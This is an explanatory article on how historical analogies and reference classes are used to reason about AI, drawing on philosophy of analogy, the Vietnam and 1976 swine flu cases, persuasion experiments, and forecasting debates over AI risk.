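# Historical analogies for artificial intelligence: how to draw them and where they fail

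## What a historical analogy claims

A historical analogy is an inference that because a past case and a present one share some features, they will share another. Politicians, executives and researchers often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with electricity, nuclear weapons, medicines, climate change and social media to draw conclusions about how fast AI will spread, how much harm it may do and which rules could restrain it. Philosophers have studied this form of argument since Aristotle, and psychologists have run experiments on how people find and use analogies.

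A common analogy is that AI is like electricity, so its effects will take decades to arrive. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) hold a careful version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They class AI with electricity and the internet as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts inventions in the sectors that use it. In slides of the same title, Narayanan names the electrification of factories as the historical analogy and expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

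The comparison has four parts. The source case is electrification, the past case that people reason from. The target case is AI, the present case that they reason about. The third part is the shared features of the two cases. The fourth is the projected feature, here delay, which people know from the source and expect in the target.

| | Electrification (source case) | AI (target case) |
|---|---|---|
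| Shared feature | Many industries could use it | Many industries can use it |
| Shared feature | Factories had to reorganise to gain from it | Firms have to reorganise to gain from it (disputed) |
| Projected feature | The large gains took decades | The large gains will take decades |

The forecast depends almost entirely on the middle row. The IMF (2025) attributes the slow payoff of general-purpose technologies to the broad reorganisation they require. Steam power meant moving workers into factories, and electrification meant revamping production lines. If firms can use AI without such upheaval, the top row still holds but no longer supports the forecast.

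### The test

The two-column layout comes from Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces the simplest example from her 1966 book, about whether there might be humans on the moon. The Earth and the moon are both spherical, but only the Earth has an atmosphere. The Earth's column lists humans, and the moon's has a question mark in that row. The rows show likenesses and differences, while each column shows what causes what within one world. The causal relations settle the question, because people need air but not a round planet, so the missing atmosphere rules out humans on the moon despite the shared shape.

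Hesse set three requirements for a good analogical argument. The two cases must share observable properties, the links within the source case must be causal, and the target must not be known to lack any essential feature of the source. The philosopher Paul Bartha, who developed his own account in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), thinks her requirements are broadly right but too strict. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), gives Benjamin Franklin's reasoning about lightning as a counterexample. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including the colour of the light and the crooked path, and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning as it attracted the fluid. His argument was good even though he knew only of a strong correlation between the twelve properties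 and this attraction, not a causal link. Bartha also objects that nobody can say which differences are "essential" until they know what conclusion the analogy is meant to support.

His replacement has two conditions. First, the source case must show a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome, which may be a cause, a strong correlation or, in mathematics, a proof. Second, it must be possible for the same connection to hold in the target case, with no critical difference that would break it. For a claim about AI and an earlier technology, this means asking what produced the outcome in the old case and whether AI has it too.

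A supporting condition is a feature of the source case that helped produce its outcome. If the target lacks that feature, the lesson fails. The need to rebuild production lines is a supporting condition of the electricity forecast. Electricity's usefulness in many industries counts as one only if it contributed to the delay. Often nobody yet knows whether the target meets a condition, and the analogy then remains unsettled. A failed analogy does not prove the opposite conclusion, because AI's effects could still take decades for reasons unrelated to factories, such as legal liability or a shortage of electric power.

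Counting similarities cannot replace this work. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion, and textbooks still advise that more similarities make a stronger analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same formal properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but no one would infer from this that congruent line segments do too.

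Bartha distinguishes sound analogies that make a conclusion probable to some degree from those that show only that it deserves investigation. Franklin's argument was of the second kind, and he ended it with "Let the experiment be made." People who compare AI with past technologies can seldom run an experiment, and they can easily slide from "worth taking seriously" to "likely" without new evidence.

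### Relations and surface features

The psychologist Dedre Gentner reached a related view by asking how people understand analogies. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) starts from the remark that a battery is like a reservoir. People take this to mean that both store potential energy and release it to power something else. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but this doesn't strengthen the comparison, which would hold just as well if the battery were square.

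Her theory separates attributes, which belong to one object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between objects (the planet revolves around the sun). In an analogy, people carry over relations but not attributes, and they prefer relations that are connected to one another. Gentner calls this preference the systematicity principle. When physicists likened the atom to the solar system, they carried over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planets and dropped the fact that it is hotter. Mass, unlike temperature, is connected to attraction and orbit, since if the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet.

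By this standard, the relation that matters in comparing AI with electricity is causal: gains from electricity came late because firms had to reorganise first. It matters little that both reach the user through a wire.

The theory is a good description of how people interpret analogies but a weaker guide to which analogies are sound. Bartha objects that an extra match can make an analogy's conclusion less likely. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life exists on Mars. Present-day Mars is colder than ancient Mars was and so matches Antarctica more closely. Counting matching relations should therefore favour life on Mars today, but cold makes life less likely. A historian therefore has to know whether each shared feature made the outcome more or less likely.

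Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reviews experiments on which precedents people recall. Participants memorised some cases and then met new ones. They mostly recalled old cases that resembled the new one on the surface, and missed those with the same underlying structure. Critics replied that memorising laboratory stories is artificial, and showed that people produce far more analogies when trying to persuade somebody. But those people might have been inventing analogies instead of remembering them. In 2015 the psychologists Trench and Minervino avoided this problem by using popular films that participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. They described a situation with the same structure as a film's plot and asked for a persuasive analogy. When the situation also looked like the film, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when it did not.

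Policy debate is also a persuasion task, so there is some reason to expect the same bias there, with people favouring precedents that look like AI (such as another digital product) over ones that work like it. This is somewhat less worrying because surface and structural likeness often go together in ordinary life, and experts are better than novices at recalling cases by structure.

### Metaphors, precedents and base rates

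People often treat three other kinds of reasoning as historical analogies. Somebody who calls a chatbot a parrot is using a metaphor. The word suggests mimicry without understanding but leaves open which other features of parrots apply. Bartha distinguishes the two by precision, since an analogy states its similarities explicitly while a metaphor is evocative and open-ended. The line is blurry, and Gentner regards most metaphors as fundamentally analogies. Still, events can't contradict a metaphor until someone draws an explicit forecast from it.

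Legal precedent looks much closer to historical analogy. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it. The maker owed a duty of reasonable care because it could foresee the harm and the consumer had no chance to examine the product. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to apply it to a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of the defects. The lack of any chance to inspect was therefore a supporting condition. Unlike a historical analogy, which settles nothing and which events can prove wrong, these rulings decided what the law required and settled the question for the parties.

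A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster groups with a new one. Suppose a historian lists twenty general-purpose technologies and finds that fifteen needed more than thirty years to raise productivity. The base rate is 75%, and a forecaster could apply it to AI without knowing why any of the fifteen was slow. A forecaster who draws an analogy with electricity alone has only one case and needs to know why electricity was slow to raise productivity.

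### Describing, predicting and prescribing

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly use a single comparison, "AI is normal technology", in three ways: as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat it. The description only has to be accurate about AI today, but the prediction has to pass the test above. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that deployment links the past to the future. Benefits and risks arise when people put AI to use, and organisations, laws and habits change slowly however good the models become. They conclude that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the rival forecast *AI 2027*, instead emphasises AI systems that improve AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the bottlenecks lie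 outside the technology, so better technical design cannot remove them. The two sides disagree about whether AI meets the supporting condition, and more facts about the electrification of factories would not settle that.

The prescription needs still more support than the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and adapt, and to promote diffusion, the spread of a technology among users and the growth in how much they use it. Someone else could accept their whole forecast and conclude that decades of delay leave ample time to write strict rules. The disagreement would be partly about which policies work and partly about values, and neither can be settled by the electricity precedent alone.

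### Fifty-five comparisons

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* and noted what each one leads policymakers to emphasise. He sorts them into five groups:

- what AI is (a brain, a black box, a field of science)
- how it works (an agent, an evolutionary process)
- how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a moral patient)
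- how people use it (a weapon, an adviser, the new electricity)
- its side effects (a pollutant, a driver of catastrophic risk)

Most of the 55 analogies Maas lists don't refer to a past event or technology, so they are not historical analogies in the strict sense. Maas uses "analogy" and "metaphor" more or less interchangeably.

Different analogies for AI can support opposite policies. People who see AI as a field of science favour openness and free publication, while those who see it as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons think about races between states and proliferation, so secrecy looks prudent to them. Lawyers are also using competing analogies in disputes over copyright. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called these systems collage tools that store compressed copies of the pictures they learned from, which suggests infringement. Their opponents compared the systems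 to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting, which suggests fair use or no copyright issue.

Such choices have some measurable effect. Maas cites a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order responses, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures. A majority still favoured law and order under both descriptions.

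Maas holds that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is fair for descriptions but too generous for predictions, as one of his own cases suggests. Computer security specialists publish software flaws, which has traditionally helped defenders because a known flaw can be patched. Some people argue by analogy for publishing AI research that others could misuse. Maas points out that the weaknesses AI exploits may lie in society, where patching them can be very difficult or impossible. If so, a forecast that openness will favour defenders is mistaken, because the security precedent depends on flaws that can be patched.

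### AI terms, and five features that may break the link

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Engineers set these numbers through training rather than by hand. During training, a computer works through enormous quantities of examples and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the output. The finished numbers are called the model weights, and they fit in a file. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models.

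Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable models. Many keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet. Open-weight models have weights that anyone may download. An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little human direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as becoming more capable and reliable, though still prone to basic errors.

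People who doubt that old lessons carry over to AI usually appeal to one or more of five features. Each feature matters where it removes a condition that supports the analogy, but its novelty alone does not defeat the analogy.

- AI is general-purpose: one model can write software, draft contracts and answer medical questions, so a rule for a single industry reaches only part of its use.
- It is increasingly agentic: a system can take many steps between one human decision and the next.
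- It is cheap to copy: training may cost a fortune, but duplicating the weights costs almost nothing, whereas nuclear controls could rely on scarce material.
- It improves fast: the model that regulators studied may be out of date before their rule takes effect.
- It is opaque: developers can read every number in a model and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer.

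## How policymakers use historical analogies

Scholars of foreign policy disagree about whether historical analogies guide officials' thinking or whether officials decide for strategic or domestic political reasons and then look for a piece of history that will persuade Congress or the public. The disagreement matters because criticising an analogy is more likely to change an official's mind if the analogy shaped the decision. For example, someone who sincerely believes that AI needs a Manhattan Project, like the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, might reconsider on learning that AI lacks a condition of that programme's success, whereas someone who uses the phrase to win a budget can find another one.

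The historian Ernest May argued in 1973 that analogies guide officials and tend to mislead them, because officials seize on the first comparison that comes to mind and don't test whether it fits. In 1976 the political scientist Robert Jervis traced the problem to people remembering how an event turned out but paying little attention to its causes, which makes the lessons they draw "superficial and overgeneralized" (quoted in a review of this research, *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, by Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024).

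In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong made a more detailed case that analogies guide decisions, and listed six tasks that an analogy performs for a decision maker. One of his examples is President Harry Truman, who likened North Korea's invasion of South Korea in 1950 to Hitler's early moves in the 1930s.

| Task | What Truman drew from the 1930s |
|---|---|
| Define the situation | The invasion is an act of aggression |
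| Assess the stakes | They are high, as they were with Hitler |
| Suggest a response | Intervene |
| Predict its chance of success | Early resistance might have stopped Hitler, so it could work here |
| Judge whether it is right | Resisting is a moral duty |
| Warn of dangers | Appeasement is riskier than fighting |

Officials who accept an analogy draw from it both a policy and their reasons for approving that policy, so they have no independent check on it. Drawing on psychology, Khong adds that people who have adopted an analogy favour evidence that fits it and discount the rest.

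### Vietnam in 1965

By the summer of 1965 the United States had about 70,000 troops in South Vietnam, whose government was losing ground to the communist Viet Cong. President Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether to send many more. His advisers drew on three earlier conflicts. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and he went on to take more. In 1950, American troops had saved South Korea, but China entered the war after those troops advanced into North Korea. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese communists had beaten the French, who soon gave up the war.

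All three analogies came up when Johnson met his advisers on 21 July. According to the State Department's *Notes of Meeting*, the diplomat Henry Cabot Lodge warned that staying out carried the greater risk of world war and saw a "similarity to our indolence at Munich". George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked whether the Viet Cong might avoid open battle, as they had against the French. As a warning, he also showed Johnson a chart of casualties and public support from the Korean War. He thought mounting losses would create irresistible pressure for a larger war.

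McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had already argued in a memo to Johnson, *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965), that the French and American cases were "not fundamentally analogous". He compared them separately on politics, military strength and opinion at home. He wrote that France had been a colonial power trying to restore its rule, while the United States was answering a call for help. The French public had been deeply divided, whereas 62% of Americans in a June poll approved of Johnson's handling of the crisis.

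The memo is more careful than May's account suggests, but it has a serious flaw. Bundy compared France after seven years of fighting with the United States near the start of its own ground war. If a long war wears down support at home, the high approval in 1965 could disappear, and Bundy's argument depended on a lasting difference between the two countries.

Khong's main evidence is the combination of options that Johnson chose. For the air war, Johnson could continue occasional reprisals, bomb massively or step up the bombing gradually. On the ground, he could withdraw, carry on as before, send 100,000 troops, order heavy strikes by the Strategic Air Command, or call up the reserves and declare an emergency. He chose gradual bombing and the 100,000 troops. A wish to contain communism or protect American credibility would explain why he fought, but Khong argues that those aims alone would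 have favoured the harsher options, for which the military was lobbying. The Korean analogy explains both the force and the restraint, because officials who took Korea as their model would expect intervention to work and would avoid anything likely to bring China in.

Sceptics can reply that several other motives fit the same choice. At the July meeting Johnson mentioned his "economic and health projects", which a reserve call-up and a declared emergency could have put at risk. Khong answers the charge that officials use analogies only to win over the public by pointing to declassified records in which they used them repeatedly in private. This supports his explanation, but officials also have to persuade each other, and Lodge was arguing a case in front of the president. Khong's explanation is most convincing on the fear of China, since Korea was the obvious evidence for it, and less convincing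 on the reserves, where domestic politics would explain the decision just as well.

### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 influenza broke out among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that some recruits had caught a swine flu virus related to the one that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written for the health department, uses files and interviews with the participants to reconstruct what followed.

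Estimates of the danger grew as they moved up through the government. On 10 March an advisory committee of outside experts agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most members privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, but none gave a figure aloud. David Sencer, the director of the CDC, then wrote a memo describing "a strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and recommending that the government aim to vaccinate 213 million people in three months. On 15 March David Mathews, the health secretary, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Mathews seems to have doubled the 1918 death toll because the population had doubled.

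President Gerald Ford announced on 24 March that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States". Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December because some of those vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. A later review, *Vaccine Hesitancy*, estimates about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would mean roughly 450 cases.

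In private, officials clearly had 1918 in mind. When Mathews's staff first heard about the virus, their meeting turned to family stories about 1918. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, had heard "ghastly tales" from his father, a physician. Mathews sent colleagues copies of a new history of the pandemic and gave one to Ford. But Neustadt and Fineberg also found motives that had little to do with 1918. Several specialists wanted to show the public the value of preventive medicine, and one participant called Sencer's memo "a gun to our head" because someone would leak it if Ford refused. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Mathews may have written his alarming note partly out of conviction and partly to impress the man who controlled the money.

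Sencer and Donald Millar, who ran the programme at the CDC, later disputed part of this history. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), they wrote that the CDC had played down 1918 and compared the threat with the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968. That account fits poorly with Sencer's own memo, which included the 1918 death toll among its opening facts, as the chapter *Sencer Decides* in Neustadt and Fineberg's study shows.

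The choice of precedent mattered because following the example of 1957 would have meant a much smaller programme. That year the surgeon general had recommended that people get vaccinated through their ordinary doctors, aiming to alert the public without alarming it. A small chance of a pandemic like the one in 1918 might have justified vaccinating the whole country in three months, but hardly one like that of 1957.

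### Neustadt and May's procedure

Neustadt and May later wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986), a guide to using history in government. In their procedure, analysts first separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they only presume. They then list the similarities and differences between the past event and the present one. Finally, they test their presumptions by asking experts for odds and by asking what new evidence would change their minds.

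Applied to swine flu in March 1976, the first step would have looked something like this:

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| The virus had spread between recruits | Whether it would spread beyond Fort Dix | A new type of virus brings a pandemic |
| People under 50 lacked antibodies to it | How severe it would be | Pandemics come about every 11 years |
| One recruit had died | Whether it was spreading unnoticed | A mass vaccination would be safe |

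The 11-year cycle was the easiest presumption to challenge. Dowdle (2006), in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, explains that the cycle depended on counting the 1947 epidemic as a pandemic, although its virus had not changed enough to qualify. Without 1947, the gaps between pandemics since 1890 were 28, 39 and 11 years. Researchers at a meeting in Switzerland were already questioning the cycle in January 1976, the month of the Fort Dix outbreak.

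The list of likenesses with 1918 would have included a related virus and young adults without immunity. One difference was that doctors now had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many victims in 1918. Another was that swine flu had been mild when it last circulated among people in the 1920s. The lack of spread after Fort Dix was weak evidence of a third difference, because in 1918, too, months had passed between an early outbreak at an army camp in April and the widespread outbreaks of late summer.

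So the procedure would have shown that making the vaccine and injecting it were separate decisions, not that the vaccine was unnecessary. Manufacturers had to start soon, while they still had the flocks that supplied fertilised eggs, but officials could have waited for more evidence before vaccinating anyone. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, asked what evidence would justify stockpiling the vaccine instead of using it. Nobody answered him. Neustadt and May gave the name "Alexander's question" to asking what evidence would change one's mind. Asking for odds would also have helped. That spring, 15 scientists and epidemiologists put the probability of further swine flu outbreaks at 0.10 and expected any epidemic to resemble 1957 or 1968 more than 1918.

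Sencer's staff had reason to reject stockpiling, since the vaccine took two weeks to give protection and they feared that air travel would spread the virus faster than clinics could respond. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable once it is known, also makes Alexander's caution look wiser. Neustadt and May took one of their questions from the swine flu case, so that question's success there doesn't independently test their method.

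### Experiments on students and the public

Experiments, unlike archives, can isolate the effect of an analogy. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave students a fictional crisis in which a small democracy faced an aggressive neighbour. Some versions included details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, and others included details that recalled Vietnam, such as refugees fleeing in small boats. These details had no bearing on what the United States should do, yet students who read the Second World War version recommended more forceful intervention than those who read the Vietnam version. The result supports the view that analogies guide judgement, and it fits Gentner's evidence that surface resemblance reminds people of old cases.

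Blair and colleagues tested public persuasion in three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans. Participants read about a future crisis and the president's response to it. Some also read a historical analogy that the president used to justify the response:

- The first study (1,166 people) paired a Chinese invasion of Taiwan with Munich, and a Chinese base in Panama with the Cuban Missile Crisis.
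- The second (1,809 people) paired mass killings in Myanmar with the Bosnian War, and a nuclear crisis with Iran with either the Vietnam War or the Philippine–American War.
- The third (1,469 people) returned to Taiwan and added versions in which the president cited gut instinct or the advice of government experts.

On average, an analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. It raised favourable views of the president's traits, such as competence and knowledge of history, by 14.2 points. But the comparison group read no justification, so part of the 7.4 points may come from reading any reason at all. In the third study, the analogy did better than gut instinct but did not differ detectably from expert advice. The two analogies in the Iran scenario had no statistically significant effect, possibly because they warned against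 regime change without directly supporting the limited strike the president chose.

Evidence on AI is thinner. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Some read a "social progress" message that AI could improve lives and solve problems. Others read a "Pandora's box" message that it could "spell the end of humanity", and further groups read both or neither. On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 after the hopeful message and 2.41 after the frightening one. Neither score differed significantly from the 2.50 average among people who read no message. The messages described AI's promise or danger in one sentence and didn't mention any historical case, so the results provide little evidence of how a comparison with nuclear weapons or electricity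 would affect opinion.

Officials make decisions under very different conditions from those in these experiments. Johnson's advisers chose their own precedents, argued over them for months and had classified information, whereas survey participants were given one comparison and answered a few questions. Blair and colleagues also measured approval of a choice that the president had already made, so their results concern how leaders win support for policies. They cite earlier research in which experimental effects on the public tended to recur among elites, which is some reason to think that officials find analogies persuasive too. That research cannot establish whether Johnson would have chosen differently without the memory of Korea.

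Surveys also miss the legal effect an official's comparison can have. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* describes an example from Maas's work on AI analogies. Section 230, a 1996 American law, protects websites from liability for other people's content. If judges treat a chatbot like a search engine, its maker will probably share that protection, but if they treat it as a creator of content, the maker could be liable for what the chatbot produces.

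## Choosing a reference class, and how prior views shape the choice

Forecasters who distrust the causal story behind a single analogy can instead forecast from the base rate of similar cases before considering the details of the new one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed this method in the 1970s and later named it the outside view. Reasoning from the details of the new case is the inside view.

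Kahneman liked to illustrate the difference with a failure of his own. He had joined a team in Israel that was writing a school course on decision making, and its members guessed that they needed about two more years. He then asked a curriculum expert on the team how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had just guessed two years himself, without thinking of those teams, and the course ended up taking eight.

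Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish specialist in large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure. Planners collect finished projects of the same kind, work out how far each one overran its budget, and raise their own estimate to match. Under British guidance from 2004, railway planners who would accept a one-in-five chance of overrunning were to add 57% to their estimate. This raised the base estimate for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh from £255 million to £400 million.

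Forecasting tournaments provide broader evidence, because organisers can score thousands of people on the same questions. A US intelligence research agency ran several between 2010 and 2020. One question was whether North Korea would launch a missile of medium or longer range in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong-un's need for attention, while another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues trained a program to spot explanations that, like the second, compared the case with earlier ones.

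Forecasters who made more of these comparisons were more accurate. The correlation was 0.18 among 485 people in the 2019 tournament and 0.32 across 1,948 yearly records from an earlier one. These correlations are modest, accounting for about 3% and 10% of the variation in accuracy. Better forecasters also wrote more, and longer explanations contain more comparisons, though length alone predicted accuracy less well than the number of comparisons did. The earlier tournament's organisers randomly assigned some people to training that covered reference classes, which improved accuracy by about 0.09 standard deviations. The training also taught other skills, so reference classes can account for only part of that small gain.

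All these questions closed within weeks or about a year, and North Korea had launched missiles before, so there were past launches to count. A question about what AI will do to humanity by 2100 will take much longer to resolve, and it has no earlier cases to count.

### Which cases are similar?

*Multitudinous outside views*, a 2020 forum essay by a superforecaster (someone with a top record in forecasting tournaments), uses the question of how long Kim Jong-un will live to show that forecasters run out of cases as they choose more relevant reference classes. North Korean men live to 68 on average. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators of small countries look more relevant than either group. Dictators of small nuclear powers who saw Muammar Gaddafi killed after giving up his nuclear programme look more relevant still, but Kim is the only one.

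Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and no rule determines which class is right. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that nearly every theory of probability faces some version of the problem, including theories that don't define probability as a frequency. On his view, probabilities are always relative to a condition, so nobody can give the chance that Kim reaches 70, only the chance given that he is a North Korean man, or a dictator, or one of his father's sons.

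For AI the differences can be enormous. Suppose the question is whether AI will end humanity. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a chance from a short record: if an event happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The rule assumes that every value of the underlying chance was equally likely before the first trial. In effect it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so it gives 1/2 when there have been no trials and a chance above zero for something that has never happened.

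These rough counts are only for illustration:

| Reference class | Outcome counted | Record | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies | Humanity ended | 0 in 100 | 1/102, about 1% |
| Great changes in economic growth (farming, industry) | Humanity ended | 0 in 2 | 1/4, or 25% |
| Continents occupied by a more capable species (modern humans) | Most kinds of large mammal died out | 3 in 5 | 4/7, about 57% |

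The 1% estimate depends on what counts as a technology. With a list of 1,000, it would be 0.1%. The rule also assumes that every technology has the same unknown chance of causing human extinction, which is hard to believe when the list includes both zip fasteners and hydrogen bombs. The count of extinctions would be zero however dangerous technology was, because nobody would survive to record one.

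The 25% comes mostly from the rule's imaginary trials, since two real trials don't move the estimate far from 1/2. This class is also weak because a forecaster would only put AI in it if they already believed that AI will transform the economy.

The 57% figure is based on Australia and the two Americas, which lost most kinds of large mammal they had after people arrived, while Africa and Eurasia kept most of theirs. Changes in climate may explain some of the losses. Counting species instead of continents gives about 5%, because only a few hundred of some 6,000 mammal species have died out since modern humans spread. So the estimate changes roughly tenfold within a single reference class, even before we ask whether AI resembles an arriving species.

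Researchers have used Laplace's rule to forecast when AI will match people across a wide range of tasks, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews one such model, published by Tom Davidson in 2021, whose results also depend on how a trial is defined. If each calendar year since 1956, when the field got its name, counts as a trial, there had been 65 failures by 2021, and the chance of success in the next year was about 1.5%. Counting increases in computing power instead fits many more trials into a few years of heavy spending, so success is expected sooner. Davidson's central estimates range from the middle of the century to the 2030s, depending on such choices.

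### What forecasters do about it

The superforecaster's essay recommends consulting several classes. That protects against one badly chosen class, but the forecaster still has to combine the answers. A simple average of the three figures in the table is 28%. Averaging the odds geometrically, as many forecasters prefer, gives 14%. Leaving out the continents cuts the simple average to 13%. One commenter on the essay pointed out that people choose from the few classes that come to mind, and should therefore be less confident. Another offered $100 to anyone who could solve the problem by the end of the following year.

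It is better to give more weight to reference classes that share causes with the new case. The essay's other example is Tesla's share price, which stood at $1,800 after spending 90% of the previous year between $200 and $1,000. Past prices were useless as a reference class. The writer explains in the comments that a forecaster who thinks of share prices as random walks would look at the size of past movements instead. For AI, this means asking what killed the large mammals (hunting, for example) and whether AI would do anything comparable to people, which is the same test a single analogy has to pass.

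However, this answer gives up much of the outside view's appeal, because forecasters who turned to counting out of distrust for causal stories now need one to decide what to count. The essay acknowledges that models of the world determine reference classes, so demographers, political scientists and financial analysts will each choose different ones. It guesses that the economist Robin Hanson would class AI with supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much capital. AI has since attracted a great deal of capital, so it no longer fits that class, but no one has settled whether the class was a good one.

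Forecasters can also treat the base rate as a starting point and adjust it. The instructions for AI agents in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training them to forecast, also put the base rate before the specifics. Adjustment works well when the starting points are close together or the evidence is strong. Suppose two people put the chance that AI will end humanity at 1% and 57%, then see evidence that is ten times more likely if it will than if it won't. They move to 9% and 93%. To get from 1% to 57%, the first person would need evidence that is about 131 times more likely if AI will end humanity than if it won't.

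Some analysts prefer a range to a single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen a star on one side, and the three sides you haven't seen may also have stars, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. CSET calls the lower figure belief and the upper figure plausibility, and recommends using both for AI risk because the uncertainty comes more from ignorance than from randomness. Giving two numbers would be more honest than giving 28%, but a range from 1% to 57% does little to help a government decide what to do.

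On the internet forums where many AI forecasters argue, some contributors want to retire the phrase "outside view". They complain that people now apply it to trend lines, expert surveys, deference to common opinion and even the feeling that talk of powerful AI sounds like science fiction, and that this gives all of these the good reputation that counting similar cases earned in experiments. Critics replied that most people do explain which method they mean, that intellectuals in general still neglect base rates, and that it would be enough to write "an outside view" instead of "the outside view".

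Another participant thought people would relabel whatever they were doing as "reference class forecasting", and proposed a stricter rule. If the new case differs from the members of the class more than those members differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and should say so. By that rule, all three rows of the table are probably analogies, though the percentages make them look like statistics.

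### Opposite starting points

If no rule determines the reference class, people may choose one that supports what they already believe. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint effort by opponents to find out why they disagree. Its 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and the other eleven, all experts in relevant fields, were "concerned". They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and by video.

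| Median answer | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. Concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

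Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. A general belief in slow progress does not explain it either, since the skeptics were just as sure as their opponents that very capable AI would arrive this century. They expected slow change in the consequences of AI, not in its abilities. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of the model GPT-4. A fourth had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arose, which is a small piece of evidence that reference classes sometimes change forecasts and are not just used to justify them afterwards.

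The study can't show which came first in general, because the institute recruited people who already disagreed. The lack of agreement at the end doesn't prove bad faith either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars surveyed about other adversarial collaborations reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

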